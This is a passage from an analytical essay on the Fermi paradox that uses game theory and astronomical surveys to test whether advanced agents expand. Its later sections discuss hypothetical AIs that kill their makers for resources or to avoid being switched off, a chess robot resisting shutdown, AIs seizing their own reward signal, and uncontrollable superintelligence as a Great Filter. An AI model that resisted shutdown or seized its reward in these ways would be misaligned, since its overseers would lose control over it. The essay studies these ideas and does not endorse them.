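Slowing growth on a crowded planet is consistent with the claim that advanced agents expand. An agent that wants resources has good reason not to ruin its only supply of them, and Haqq-Misra and Baum say that a slow-growing humanity could still colonize space. A counterexample would be a civilization that could collect sunlight in space without harming its planet but didn't. No human society has reached that stage, so the examples of the !Kung San and Bhutan don't show how one would choose.

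A few restrained civilizations would not refute Bostrom's formal statement, which covers only "many" agents. Finding that most old, capable civilizations were content with little would count against it.

Fear and preference should also have different observable effects. A ruler that feared only distant colonies would still have reason to enclose its own star. If fear keeps civilizations at home, the Milky Way should therefore contain isolated Dyson spheres, whereas if they simply want no more than they have, it should contain none. Present surveys can't rule out nearly complete 300 K spheres around up to about one in 50,000 nearby stars, so fearful civilizations rarer than that could have gone undetected.

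## Hiding from rivals

An agent might want every star within reach and still leave them all alone because it fears being seen. The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin made this explanation famous in *The Dark Forest* (2008). *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (Rao, 2016) describes the argument as starting from two axioms, that life aims to survive and that matter is finite.

Mind Matters (2021) names two further assumptions. The first is "chains of suspicion", in which neither civilization can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. A question sent to a star 50 light-years away would get no answer for a century, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that the two sides could translate each other's messages. The second is a "technological explosion". Human technology took about 300 years to develop, an instant on a cosmic scale, so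 a harmless neighbour could be deadly by the time a weapon reaches it. Liu's hunters therefore keep quiet and shoot anyone they find.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) distinguishes hiding, which it calls "Dark Forest", from sending out probes to destroy possible rivals in advance, which it calls "Berserker". Hiding makes sense only if some civilization is hunting others, or if enough civilizations believe that one is.

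### Deadly probes

The idea that some civilizations hunt others is older than the novel. In *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin (1983) imagined that perhaps one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and builds self-copying probes that destroy other species soon after they discover radio. He thought this fitted all the facts. It also avoids the objection that a single exception would break the silence, because it needs only one hostile species to silence the rest.

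In a message quoted in *re: low profile* (Bishop, 1996), Hanson described a Galaxy full of life "all trying to play dead" as a favourite idea of the best science fiction writers. Hanson thought the situation deserved a game-theoretic simulation. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) later presented a game-theoretic analysis of deadly probes.

Hunter probes may be bad at clearing a galaxy, however. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) quotes a study of probes that prey on other probes. The study found that large numbers of prey can survive throughout the Galaxy, which makes predation "in effect not a solution at all". Brin's probes attack young civilizations at home, which is easier, but any species that had already launched its own probes might escape them.

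### When hiding pays

Suppose two civilizations, A and B, live within reach of each other. The stars around them offer 100 units of power, and a civilization can take one unit without being seen. A civilization that expands is visible, and the other strikes it. An expander survives a strike with probability *s*, and if its attacker was hidden, it then destroys the attacker. If both expand, they strike each other, and if both survive, they share the 100 units. A's expected payoffs are as follows, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

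| | B hides | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A hides | 1 | 1 − *s* |
| A expands | 100*s* | 100*s* − 50*s*² |

If *s* is 0.1 percent, A gets about 1 by hiding and 0.1 by expanding, whatever B does, so both hide. If *s* is 10 percent, A gets at most 1 by hiding and at least 9.5 by expanding, so both expand. Both switch from hiding to expanding at about 1 percent, the ratio of what A can take unseen to what it could take openly.

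The game also assumes that A has a rival. If A thinks there is only an even chance that a rival exists, it does better to expand even if every strike is fatal, because expanding has an expected payoff of 50, against 1 for hiding. To prefer hiding, A must be more than 99 percent sure that expansion would destroy it. A story can assume that it would. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) formalizes several of Liu's games, and in some of them an outsider instantly destroys any civilization that reveals its position, which amounts to setting *s* to zero.

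### Survival as a goal and as a means

The payoffs above are in resources. An agent that wanted only to survive, as Liu's first axiom assumes, would hide as long as *s* is below one half, because hiding is then safer whatever the other side does. But under the convergence thesis, survival is mostly a means to other goals. If a gamble gave Omohundro's chess robot a 2 percent chance of surviving to play 100 times as much chess, the robot should take it, because that would double the chess it can expect to play.

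An agent that gains less from extra resources would choose differently. If it values 100 units only twice as much as one, it should hide unless its chance of surviving a strike is above about half. Its wish to survive can therefore outweigh its wish for energy, so the thesis could be true even if the stars we see are unaltered. But this explanation is weakest for agents that want resources without limit, because they are the least likely to be frightened into hiding, and the unaltered stars are already stronger evidence against them than against other agents.

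Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, derives a dark forest from the thesis itself, arguing that any advanced civilization would seek self-preservation and resources, and that self-preservation implies stealth and the destruction of dangerous competitors. His explanation for a natural-looking sky also depends on the claim that such a civilization would want information from other stars and have little use for their matter or energy. He supports this claim with the apparent absence of Type III civilizations, but that absence is what his hypothesis is supposed to explain.

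### Can a hunter be sure?

The case for hiding depends on *s* being tiny, which means that hunters almost never fail. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, doubts it. Weapons are not the difficulty, since a one-ton probe at half the speed of light would hit with about half the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. The hunter's problem is to find every target, hit each of them hard enough, destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and do it all without provoking anyone else:

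P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party acts)

If the hunter is 95 percent sure of each, its chance of punishment is 18.5 percent, and at 90 percent it is 34 percent. These figures are somewhat too high because they count every failure as leading to retaliation, and Korhonen admits that survivors might be unable or unwilling to retaliate. The first three factors also give a rough value for *s*. At 95 percent each, the victim survives in some form 14 percent of the time, far above the 1 percent at which hiding stops being worthwhile. For *s* to fall below 1 percent, the hunter would have to be about 99.7 percent sure of each of the three.

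A hunter has to act on old information, which makes it harder to wipe out a civilization. Korhonen calculates that a million civilizations spread evenly through the Galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart, so a strike would arrive at least 400 years after a civilization emitted the light that revealed it. In that time, settlers travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach any of the roughly 1,000 stars within 40 light-years. If they had settled 100 of them, and a strike on each had a 99 percent chance of success, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one settlement survived. Spreading out is therefore a better defence than hiding at one star, unless the hunter already has machines waiting at all the others. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 5,000 survivors would number seven billion after about 1,400 years (Korhonen incorrectly says little more than 700), which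 is a short time for a hunter planning millions of years ahead.

A strike might also reveal the hunter to others. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and finds that ten assume a known list of players. In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack at every later step. If nobody else is around, the agent can expect to still exist at the start of 2.63 of three steps if it strikes first, against 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish a strike or protect an agent that held back. Striking is the better choice under every such possibility only if the agent puts the probability that an unseen party acts at 44.5 percent or less. With 200 later steps, that threshold falls to 3.9 percent.

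These thresholds undermine Liu's conclusion that a hunter should always fire, because a hunter that fears unseen rivals enough to hide must also fear that they will see it shoot. They don't show that striking is usually a mistake, since they allow for the worst possible third party, and Dam doesn't recommend a course of action. Jebari and Asker (2024) go further in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, arguing that one nearby civilization would suggest many unseen ones, and so perhaps that some mechanism keeps them all from attacking.

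Threats of retaliation could be such a mechanism. *Dark Forest Theory* works out when restraint is the best reply to a neighbour that would answer any strike by striking forever. Let *w* be the payoff per round when both hold back, *g* the payoff for striking a neighbour that holds back, and *p* the payoff when both strike. With a round-trip delay τ and a discount rate *r*, restraint holds if

*r*τ ≤ ln[(*g* − *p*)/(*g* − *w*)]

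If *w* is 10, *g* is 12 and *p* is 0, the right-hand side is 1.79. Neighbours 10 light-years apart can then keep the peace if they discount the future by less than about 9 percent a year, but neighbours 1,000 light-years apart need a rate below 0.09 percent. Only patient agents can keep the peace over long distances, and only if the victim of a first strike can still hit back.

### Would hunters wait for radio?

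A hunting civilization would not need to wait for a radio signal, because the Earth's air has held plenty of oxygen for more than two billion years, and a good telescope could detect it from many light-years away. Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that Liu seems to have forgotten about powerful telescopes. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Korhonen calls it a "deeply flawed strategy" to delay an attack until the victim has technology. Liu's own premise that technology can leap ahead makes the delay look worse, because the victim could quickly become more dangerous.

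Our survival is weaker evidence against hunters than it seems, because nobody evolves on a planet that hunters have sterilized. But if hunters strike at the first sign of life, young civilizations will arise only in places that hunters haven't reached, and will have no nearby hunter to hide from. For the galaxy to be full of hidden civilizations, hunters must be able to destroy a planet across interstellar distances yet leave living planets alone for billions of years. They might do so because most living planets never produce technology and every attack risks revealing the hunter's location. A hunter that cautious would also hesitate to attack a civilization that could shoot back.

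### The price of concealment

A civilization that wants to use a star's energy in secret has to hide the waste heat. Radiating the heat at a lower temperature would not hide the dimming of a star that rivals may have catalogued long before. Beaming it away from observers works only if the builder knows where they are, and nobody in a dark forest knows that.

The easiest disguise is natural dust, which can turn up to about 1 percent of a star's light into infrared. A civilization around a star like the Sun could hide about 4 × 10²⁴ watts this way, some 200 billion times what humanity uses. It could hide less around an old star, where that much dust would look suspicious. The game's ratio of 100 to 1 comes from this 1 percent limit and applies to a single star. A civilization that could take a million stars would get 100 million times as much power as it could hide at home, so even a one in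 100 million chance of survival would be enough reason for a maximizer to expand.

Hiding may also come too late. Baum and colleagues point out that anyone within about 100 light-years could already have received our earliest radio transmissions, and no civilization can call back signals it sent before it decided to hide. If hiding doesn't protect a civilization, it has no reason to give up starlight in order to hide.

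Some expanders might hide only for a while. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expander would conceal its advance so that its targets couldn't flee, and wouldn't build Dyson swarms until it had surrounded its targets. This fits the convergence thesis, but it does little to explain why we see no megastructures. An expander that needed 10 million years to surround everyone in its galaxy would be hidden for only a thousandth of the past 10 billion years.

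### An older power that keeps order

One old civilization might instead control the Galaxy and forbid others to alter it. In the zoo hypothesis, as Baum and colleagues describe it, established civilizations treat the Earth as a wildlife preserve and may be waiting for us to reach some milestone before making contact. Brin, quoted in Science Frontiers, offered a gentler picture of "a child's nursery, wherein adults speak softly". Civilizations might also hold back without being afraid. *What can we say about the cosmic host* discusses Bostrom's suggestion that the preferences of advanced civilizations might amount to norms that newcomers should follow, and whether this idea is mostly unfalsifiable.

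A single ruler can prevent exceptions within one galaxy only if it can act quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes 31 years to dismantle Mercury. An enforcer 10 light-years away would learn of the project 10 years after it began and, at a tenth of light speed, would take another century to arrive. The ruler would therefore need machines in nearly every system, including ours.

Such a ruler would itself be an expanding civilization. Its existence would confirm the convergence thesis's claim that capable agents spread and secure their surroundings. It would contradict the claim that they use the energy they find, unless the ruler had a reason to leave a whole galaxy's starlight alone. Security gives it a reason to stop others from building swarms, but not to refrain from building its own. Explaining the absence of visible swarms in other galaxies would require similar rulers there, or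 the same one.

If a stronger rival polices young agents, the untouched stars would not be evidence of what those agents want. They might value energy as a means to almost any goal and still leave it alone because taking it would get them destroyed.

### Telling hiding from absence

An empty galaxy and a galaxy of perfect hiders look the same, so another survey that finds no megastructures can't distinguish them. But such a survey can test whether hunters ever win. A hunter that had cleared its own galaxy could use the galaxy's starlight fairly safely, because any remaining rivals would be in other galaxies, usually millions of years away even at the speed of light. Wright and colleagues tested roughly 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a winner was using nearly all the starlight. Either there are no hunters, no hunter wins, or winners still fear attacks from other galaxies.

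If the dark forest hypothesis is right, rivals should also have destroyed some civilizations that built swarms before they learned to hide. Astronomers might therefore find swarms that brightened in the infrared and then went dark, or unexpected dust around old stars. The dust would be weak evidence of an attack, since abandoned swarms also break down into dust.

Telescopes that look for life could test for hunters that strike before technology appears. If such hunters were common, old planets with oxygen in their air should be rare. Finding many such planets would leave only hunters that wait for technology, which are harder to explain.

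Finding a quiet civilization would be more informative. A frightened civilization would suppress its radio leakage and other faint traces as well as its large works, while one content with little would have no reason to. An old neighbour that leaked signals but built nothing large would therefore be evidence against the thesis rather than for the dark forest. A working machine watching us from the asteroid belt would be evidence for a ruler.

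We could also announce ourselves and wait. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* (2012) models the choice between broadcasting and silence, and finds that the best frequency of broadcasts is roughly inversely proportional to the risk. Broadcasting is a poor test for hidden civilizations, though. Korhonen notes that a hostile listener would have to consider that the message might be bait to make it reveal itself, so it might stay silent too.

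## Whether alien civilizations tell us about artificial agents

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about machines that people might one day build. The absence of visible megastructures is evidence about life that evolved on other planets and anything it went on to build. If every alien civilization were purely biological, we would be using the behavior of evolved creatures to judge a claim about software.

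### Evolved minds and designed ones

Evolved creatures have many goals, most of which they can satisfy for a while. A fed animal stops eating, and people weigh money against friends, sleep and reputation. Bostrom expected evolved aliens to have motives related to food, injury and offspring. Such a species could choose not to expand to other stars because it was comfortable, or fail to expand because it never agreed on a plan. The typical superintelligence that Olson describes has a model of itself, a model of the world and a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), and "cares about nothing else". Finding many species that didn't expand because they were content would be weak evidence that such a machine wouldn't expand either.

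Evolved beings could also be keener to expand than machines, because selection favours creatures that multiply. Dyson's argument from population growth depends on this tendency. A machine would have descendants to house only if it wanted them.

Artificial minds don't all have to resemble a paperclip maximizer. Today's language models learn from text that people wrote. Vallstrom (2026) reports in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that they generally cooperate, as their training text would lead us to expect. The evidence is mixed, since in one comparison he cites, only one of three models from 2024 clearly did so. If future AI picks up its goals from human text, an evolved species may be a fair model of it. We don't know whether that will hold for systems much more capable than their makers, which are the ones the convergence thesis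 is about.

### Anyone who could rebuild a star

A better reason to treat the silence as evidence about AI is that a civilization able to rebuild a star would probably have built AI first. The historian Steven Dick argued in 2003 that a culture that can improve its own intelligence will do so, and that most old civilizations are therefore probably "postbiological", meaning that machines have replaced or absorbed the original species. In 2006 Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury suggested that such civilizations would move to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy, where computers run more efficiently.

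Martin Rees and Mario Livio made a similar case in Scientific American in 2024. Organic brains face chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power, and ours may already be close to them. Electronic computers don't have these limits, so Rees and Livio expect machines to eventually do nearly all the thinking.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury needs machines that can work without supervision. A civilization that can build them has very capable AI, whatever its own bodies are made of. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024), the radio astronomer who tested the G-HAT candidates, thinks civilizations usually develop advanced AI before they settle other planets. He notes that some people predict superintelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet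 may take many decades or centuries. If that order is typical, purely biological civilizations that expand are very rare.

The absence of visible megastructures is evidence about artificial agents only where such agents were free to pursue their own goals. A restrained species could keep capable AI as a tool for a million years, and the lack of megastructures around its star would then reflect the species' wishes.

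Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that civilizations die out because their populations shrink, and that machines increasingly fill the gaps. He thinks these machines don't colonize the Galaxy because they never become conscious and stop working once their makers are gone. He therefore predicts that "[m]achines will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe". But Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no feelings, and an unconscious machine with an open-ended goal would colonize just as well as a conscious one. At most, the lack of visible colonization suggests that such machines are rare, which could also be because few civilizations ever existed to build them.

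### A hostile machine should be visible

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* explains why the Great Filter can't be unfriendly AI (UFAI) killing the civilizations that built it, even if AI could wipe out humanity, as many people who worry about it think. The paper starts from a remark by Hanson, who warned that some disaster may lie ahead of us but added in brackets that it can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible."

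An AI that kills its makers and then spreads from star to star still lasts and expands, so a planet that produced one has passed the filter. If civilizations were common and usually ended this way, we should see their machines, or the machines should already have destroyed us.

The post argues that two popular worries, a filter ahead of us and misaligned AI, are in conflict. The more confident you are that most of the filter lies ahead of us, the less you should expect misaligned, expanding AI to be the main danger, because many civilizations must have reached our stage without producing a visible one. If you are confident that such AI is the main danger, you should think that most of the filter is behind us and that few civilizations have got this far. So anyone who accepts Grace's argument for a late filter needs some other disaster to explain it. A comment under the post adds that that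 disaster would be an unidentified risk much more likely than an uncontrolled AI.

Armstrong's *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) makes the argument in a few lines. An AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilization can develop one. If AI is easy to build, we are already close to building it, and the filter must be behind us. The title should be read as saying that at least one of the two is true. Several readers objected to "easily", since the argument fails if machines can't survive the trip or can't rebuild their industry when they arrive. The argument also ignores a filter that strikes just before AI. One reader doubted that such a filter could be strong, because it would have to arrive right before AI in nearly every civilization, and civilizations may develop technologies in different orders.

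Olson's idea of accidental superintelligence extends the argument to civilizations that never wanted to expand. If a thousand peaceful species had arisen where we could see them, even a 1 percent chance of such an accident for each would make an empty sky very unlikely. So a lack of desire to expand isn't enough to explain the empty sky. The aliens must also be careful, or their accidents must be harmless to everyone else.

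*The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017) discusses the lack of traces from failed friendly AIs, machines that were supposed to share their makers' aims. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes that paper while arguing that nobody can fully control advanced AI. If Yampolskiy is right, the limit should apply on every planet, so a universe with many civilizations should contain many uncontrolled machines. Their apparent absence is only weak evidence against his claim, because civilizations may be rare and an uncontrolled machine need not expand.

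Expansion close to the speed of light would also weaken the argument, because we would see few of the machines before they arrived. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) describes a hypothetical hostile AI that travels faster than light and quickly takes over the whole universe, so that only the first species ever observes the sky. The post lists among its "obvious holes" that such travel may be impossible.

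### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

Garrett nevertheless proposes that AI is the filter, and describes two ways it could end a civilization. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups use it in weapons, which escalate a conflict into nuclear war faster than people can intervene. Later, a superintelligence decides that living things need too much energy and space, and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. A species spread over several planets might survive a disaster on one and learn from it, but Garrett thinks AI arrives before a species can spread that far. He concludes that technical civilizations typically last 100 to 200 years.

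He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical factors together as about 0.1 per year, and uses an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technological ones, which gives

*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*

If civilizations transmit for only 100 to 200 years (*L* in the Drake equation), only one or two in the Galaxy would be transmitting at any time, so we would not expect radio searches to have found any.

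This accounts for radio silence much better than it accounts for the missing megastructures. *L* is an average, so a few long-lived civilizations can raise it a lot. If one civilization in a thousand lasted a billion years, the average would be about a million years, and *N* would be about 10,000. The same optimistic factors imply one new civilization every 100 years, or about 100 million per galaxy over ten billion years. In the 100,000 galaxies that Wright and colleagues tested, that would make about ten trillion civilizations. For the survey to find no galaxy full of swarms, fewer than about one in three trillion can have led to an expander of that kind, whether biological or artificial. Sandberg and colleagues argue more generally that a mechanism of self-destruction must be extremely reliable to explain the silence.

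Garrett recognizes part of the problem. He writes that a postbiological civilization would be "especially well-adapted" to space exploration and could spread through the whole Galaxy, and he takes the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations as a sign that something stops them. His filter therefore has to destroy the machines as well as their makers. Nuclear war could do that if it came before the machines could maintain themselves. The virus could not, because it would leave the superintelligence alive and in control of a planet. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a commentary on the paper, notes that searches should also have detected the activities of such machines.

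The motive Garrett gives for the killing makes this problem worse. A machine that destroys its makers to get the energy and space they use up would have the same reason to collect starlight.

Bostrom argued that for a technology to be the Great Filter, virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations must discover it, and the discovery must lead almost universally to disaster. For AI to be the filter, it must also be true that nothing that survives the disaster goes on to expand. Engineered diseases meet this condition more easily, since a germ that kills everyone would not then spread to other stars. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a danger of this sort. In one example, with a risk of about one in a thousand per year, half of all civilizations are gone after 700 years and only one in 10²⁴ remains after about 56,000. But about one in 20 would last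 3,100 years, long enough for energy use growing at 1 percent a year to reach the whole output of its star. Even this filter works only if few civilizations expand during their first few thousand years.

### AIs that break down

*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016) proposes that a flawed AI could destroy both its makers and itself. Most badly built AIs would simply crash, but a few might become very powerful despite serious flaws, such as a goal that changes whenever the AI examines it or stops making sense as the AI learns more about the world. The post points out that humans are also flawed systems that have used general reasoning to gain power. It adds that AI is a natural step for any advancing civilization, while nuclear war depends on how a species behaves.

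Omohundro would expect a self-improving system to repair flaws like these. The post's answer is that a system may pass through a dangerous range, in which it is strong enough to do great damage but not yet stable. That seems possible for some AIs but much harder to believe for all of them. A commenter imagines 100,000 AIs in our past and asks why none built simple self-copying probes before it broke down, since probes that never change wouldn't share its instability. For at least an even chance that none did, each AI's chance of launching successful probes would have to be below about one in 144,000. The author replies that machines may become less stable as they grow more powerful, so that they reach destructive technology long before they can build a probe. Another difficulty is that some of the makers might outlive the AI and spread by themselves.

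In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Walton accepts that machines and their makers might always die together, but prefers the explanation that we are the first to get this far. He rejects as contrived any story in which an AI kills its makers and then never expands. How contrived it is depends on the AI's motive. An AI that kills for resources should want more of them. One that kills to avoid being switched off no longer faces that threat once its makers are dead, and could stay on one planet if its goals needed no more. Even then, it might fear that other species would arise elsewhere, so this explanation requires an AI that kills to remove nearby threats but is unconcerned about distant ones.

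### AIs that stay at home

An AI's goals might concern only its own planet. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that most dangerous AIs would be weapons or failed attempts at friendly AI. Careful designers would limit a prototype's concerns to their own world to make it easier to reason about and to limit the damage it could do, and weapon makers would do the same for efficiency. Another commenter answers that energy is useful for nearly any goal, wherever it comes from. The first commenter replies that energy from other stars would arrive too late to help a fast-thinking machine with a local task.

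That reply works for other stars but not for the AI's own. A planet-bound AI with a demanding goal would still have reason to enclose its sun, so we would expect such goals to produce isolated Dyson spheres, and current observations don't rule out these being fairly common. For there to be no spheres at all, AIs' goals would have to be local and also need few resources. An AI that seizes control of its own reward signal, often called wireheading, might fit this description. It could keep itself satisfied with very little hardware, though it might still want defences to protect the signal for as long as possible.

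Another suggestion is an AI that wants to prevent suffering and so destroys all life on its planet. A reader pointed out that it would realize life could also develop elsewhere and would try to stop that. It would spread widely but have no particular need to enclose stars.

Rees and Livio argue that machines may stay at home because natural selection no longer shapes them. Walton, who reports this view, replies that selection acts on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, and that the speed of light would prevent an AI spread over many stars from keeping all its copies identical. He is probably right about machines that have begun to spread, but his argument doesn't explain why a single machine that makes no copies would start spreading.

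Sergey Popov, whose 2026 article Ivliev summarizes, thinks that civilizations will leave big decisions to AI and that a rational AI would reject expansion for prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that such an AI would still want backups and scientific observation. Bostrom's argument does not depend on prestige.

### Reading the character of AI from the sky

Vallstrom assumes that old societies or super-AIs probably exist, and takes our failure to see them as information about what they are like. He attributes their restraint to evolution, which rewards cooperation and which he expects to do the same for AIs. He also attributes it to diminishing returns on material resources, by which he means that the benefit grows more slowly than any root of the resources spent, as a logarithm does.

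Diminishing returns alone can't explain the restraint. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is the logarithm of the number of stars it owns. When it has a million stars, the next one adds only about a millionth of a unit. But the matter in a probe is also worth correspondingly little to the agent, so it still gains by sending the probe whenever a star yields more than the probe used. Something else has to hold the agent back, such as impatience, risk or concern for others. Vallstrom relies on concern for others when he says that cooperative agents would need a good reason to build anything with as much impact as a Type III civilization. Such concern might protect inhabited systems, but it is less clear whom an agent would harm by enclosing a star with no life around it.

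Vallstrom then draws two lessons from the silence. Super-AIs apparently reject utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize total well-being), or they would have come to relieve suffering on Earth. And an approach to AI that could produce a machine that treats the Galaxy purely as a resource is probably a dead end, or we would have seen the results. Both lessons assume that old super-AIs exist. If none do, the sky would look the same whatever goals AIs tend to have. Vallstrom offers his explanation only as a possibility, and anyone more doubtful than he is about life's origin should give it little weight.

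### What this means for AI built on Earth

The absence of visible megastructures limits the product of the number of civilizations we could see and the share of them that produce an expanding AI. It is evidence about that share only to the extent that we know how many AIs civilizations have built. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an extreme case in which a planet has a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. We would then be alone under an empty sky and still face a 90 percent chance of disaster.

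In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) examines what happens when we seem to have evidence for both a late filter and a hostile AI, although at most one of them can be a real threat. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both than for only one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that neither danger is real and a 25 percent chance for each of them. Our method for detecting dangers has a 90 percent chance of being sound, in which case it always raises an alarm for a real danger and never raises a false one. If it is faulty, each alarm independently has a 50 percent chance of sounding. If only the AI alarm sounds, the chance that we are in real danger is 95 percent. If both sound, our method must be faulty, and the chance returns to 50 percent.

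Even if we knew that many AIs had existed, astronomical observations would give us evidence mostly about the ones that expanded. Whether an AI is dangerous to its makers is a separate question.

| What the AI does | Visible from other stars | Deadly to its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Expands without limit | Yes, if it encloses stars | Yes, unless it shares their aims |
| Destroys its makers and then breaks down | No | Yes |
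| Kills its makers and pursues a local goal | One Dyson sphere at most | Yes |
| Satisfies itself cheaply | Probably not | Possibly |
| Serves makers who don't want to expand | No | No |

Suppose archaeologists established that 10,000 civilizations in the surveyed galaxies had built advanced AI, and that none of them had led to a visible expansion. By the 3/*N* rule, at most about 0.03 percent of such civilizations would produce an AI that rebuilds its galaxy. This would be strong evidence that AIs rarely have both the desire and the means to do so. Anyone about to build an AI would still need to know whether those civilizations had survived, because untouched stars could mean either that the AIs were safe or that the species had died out.
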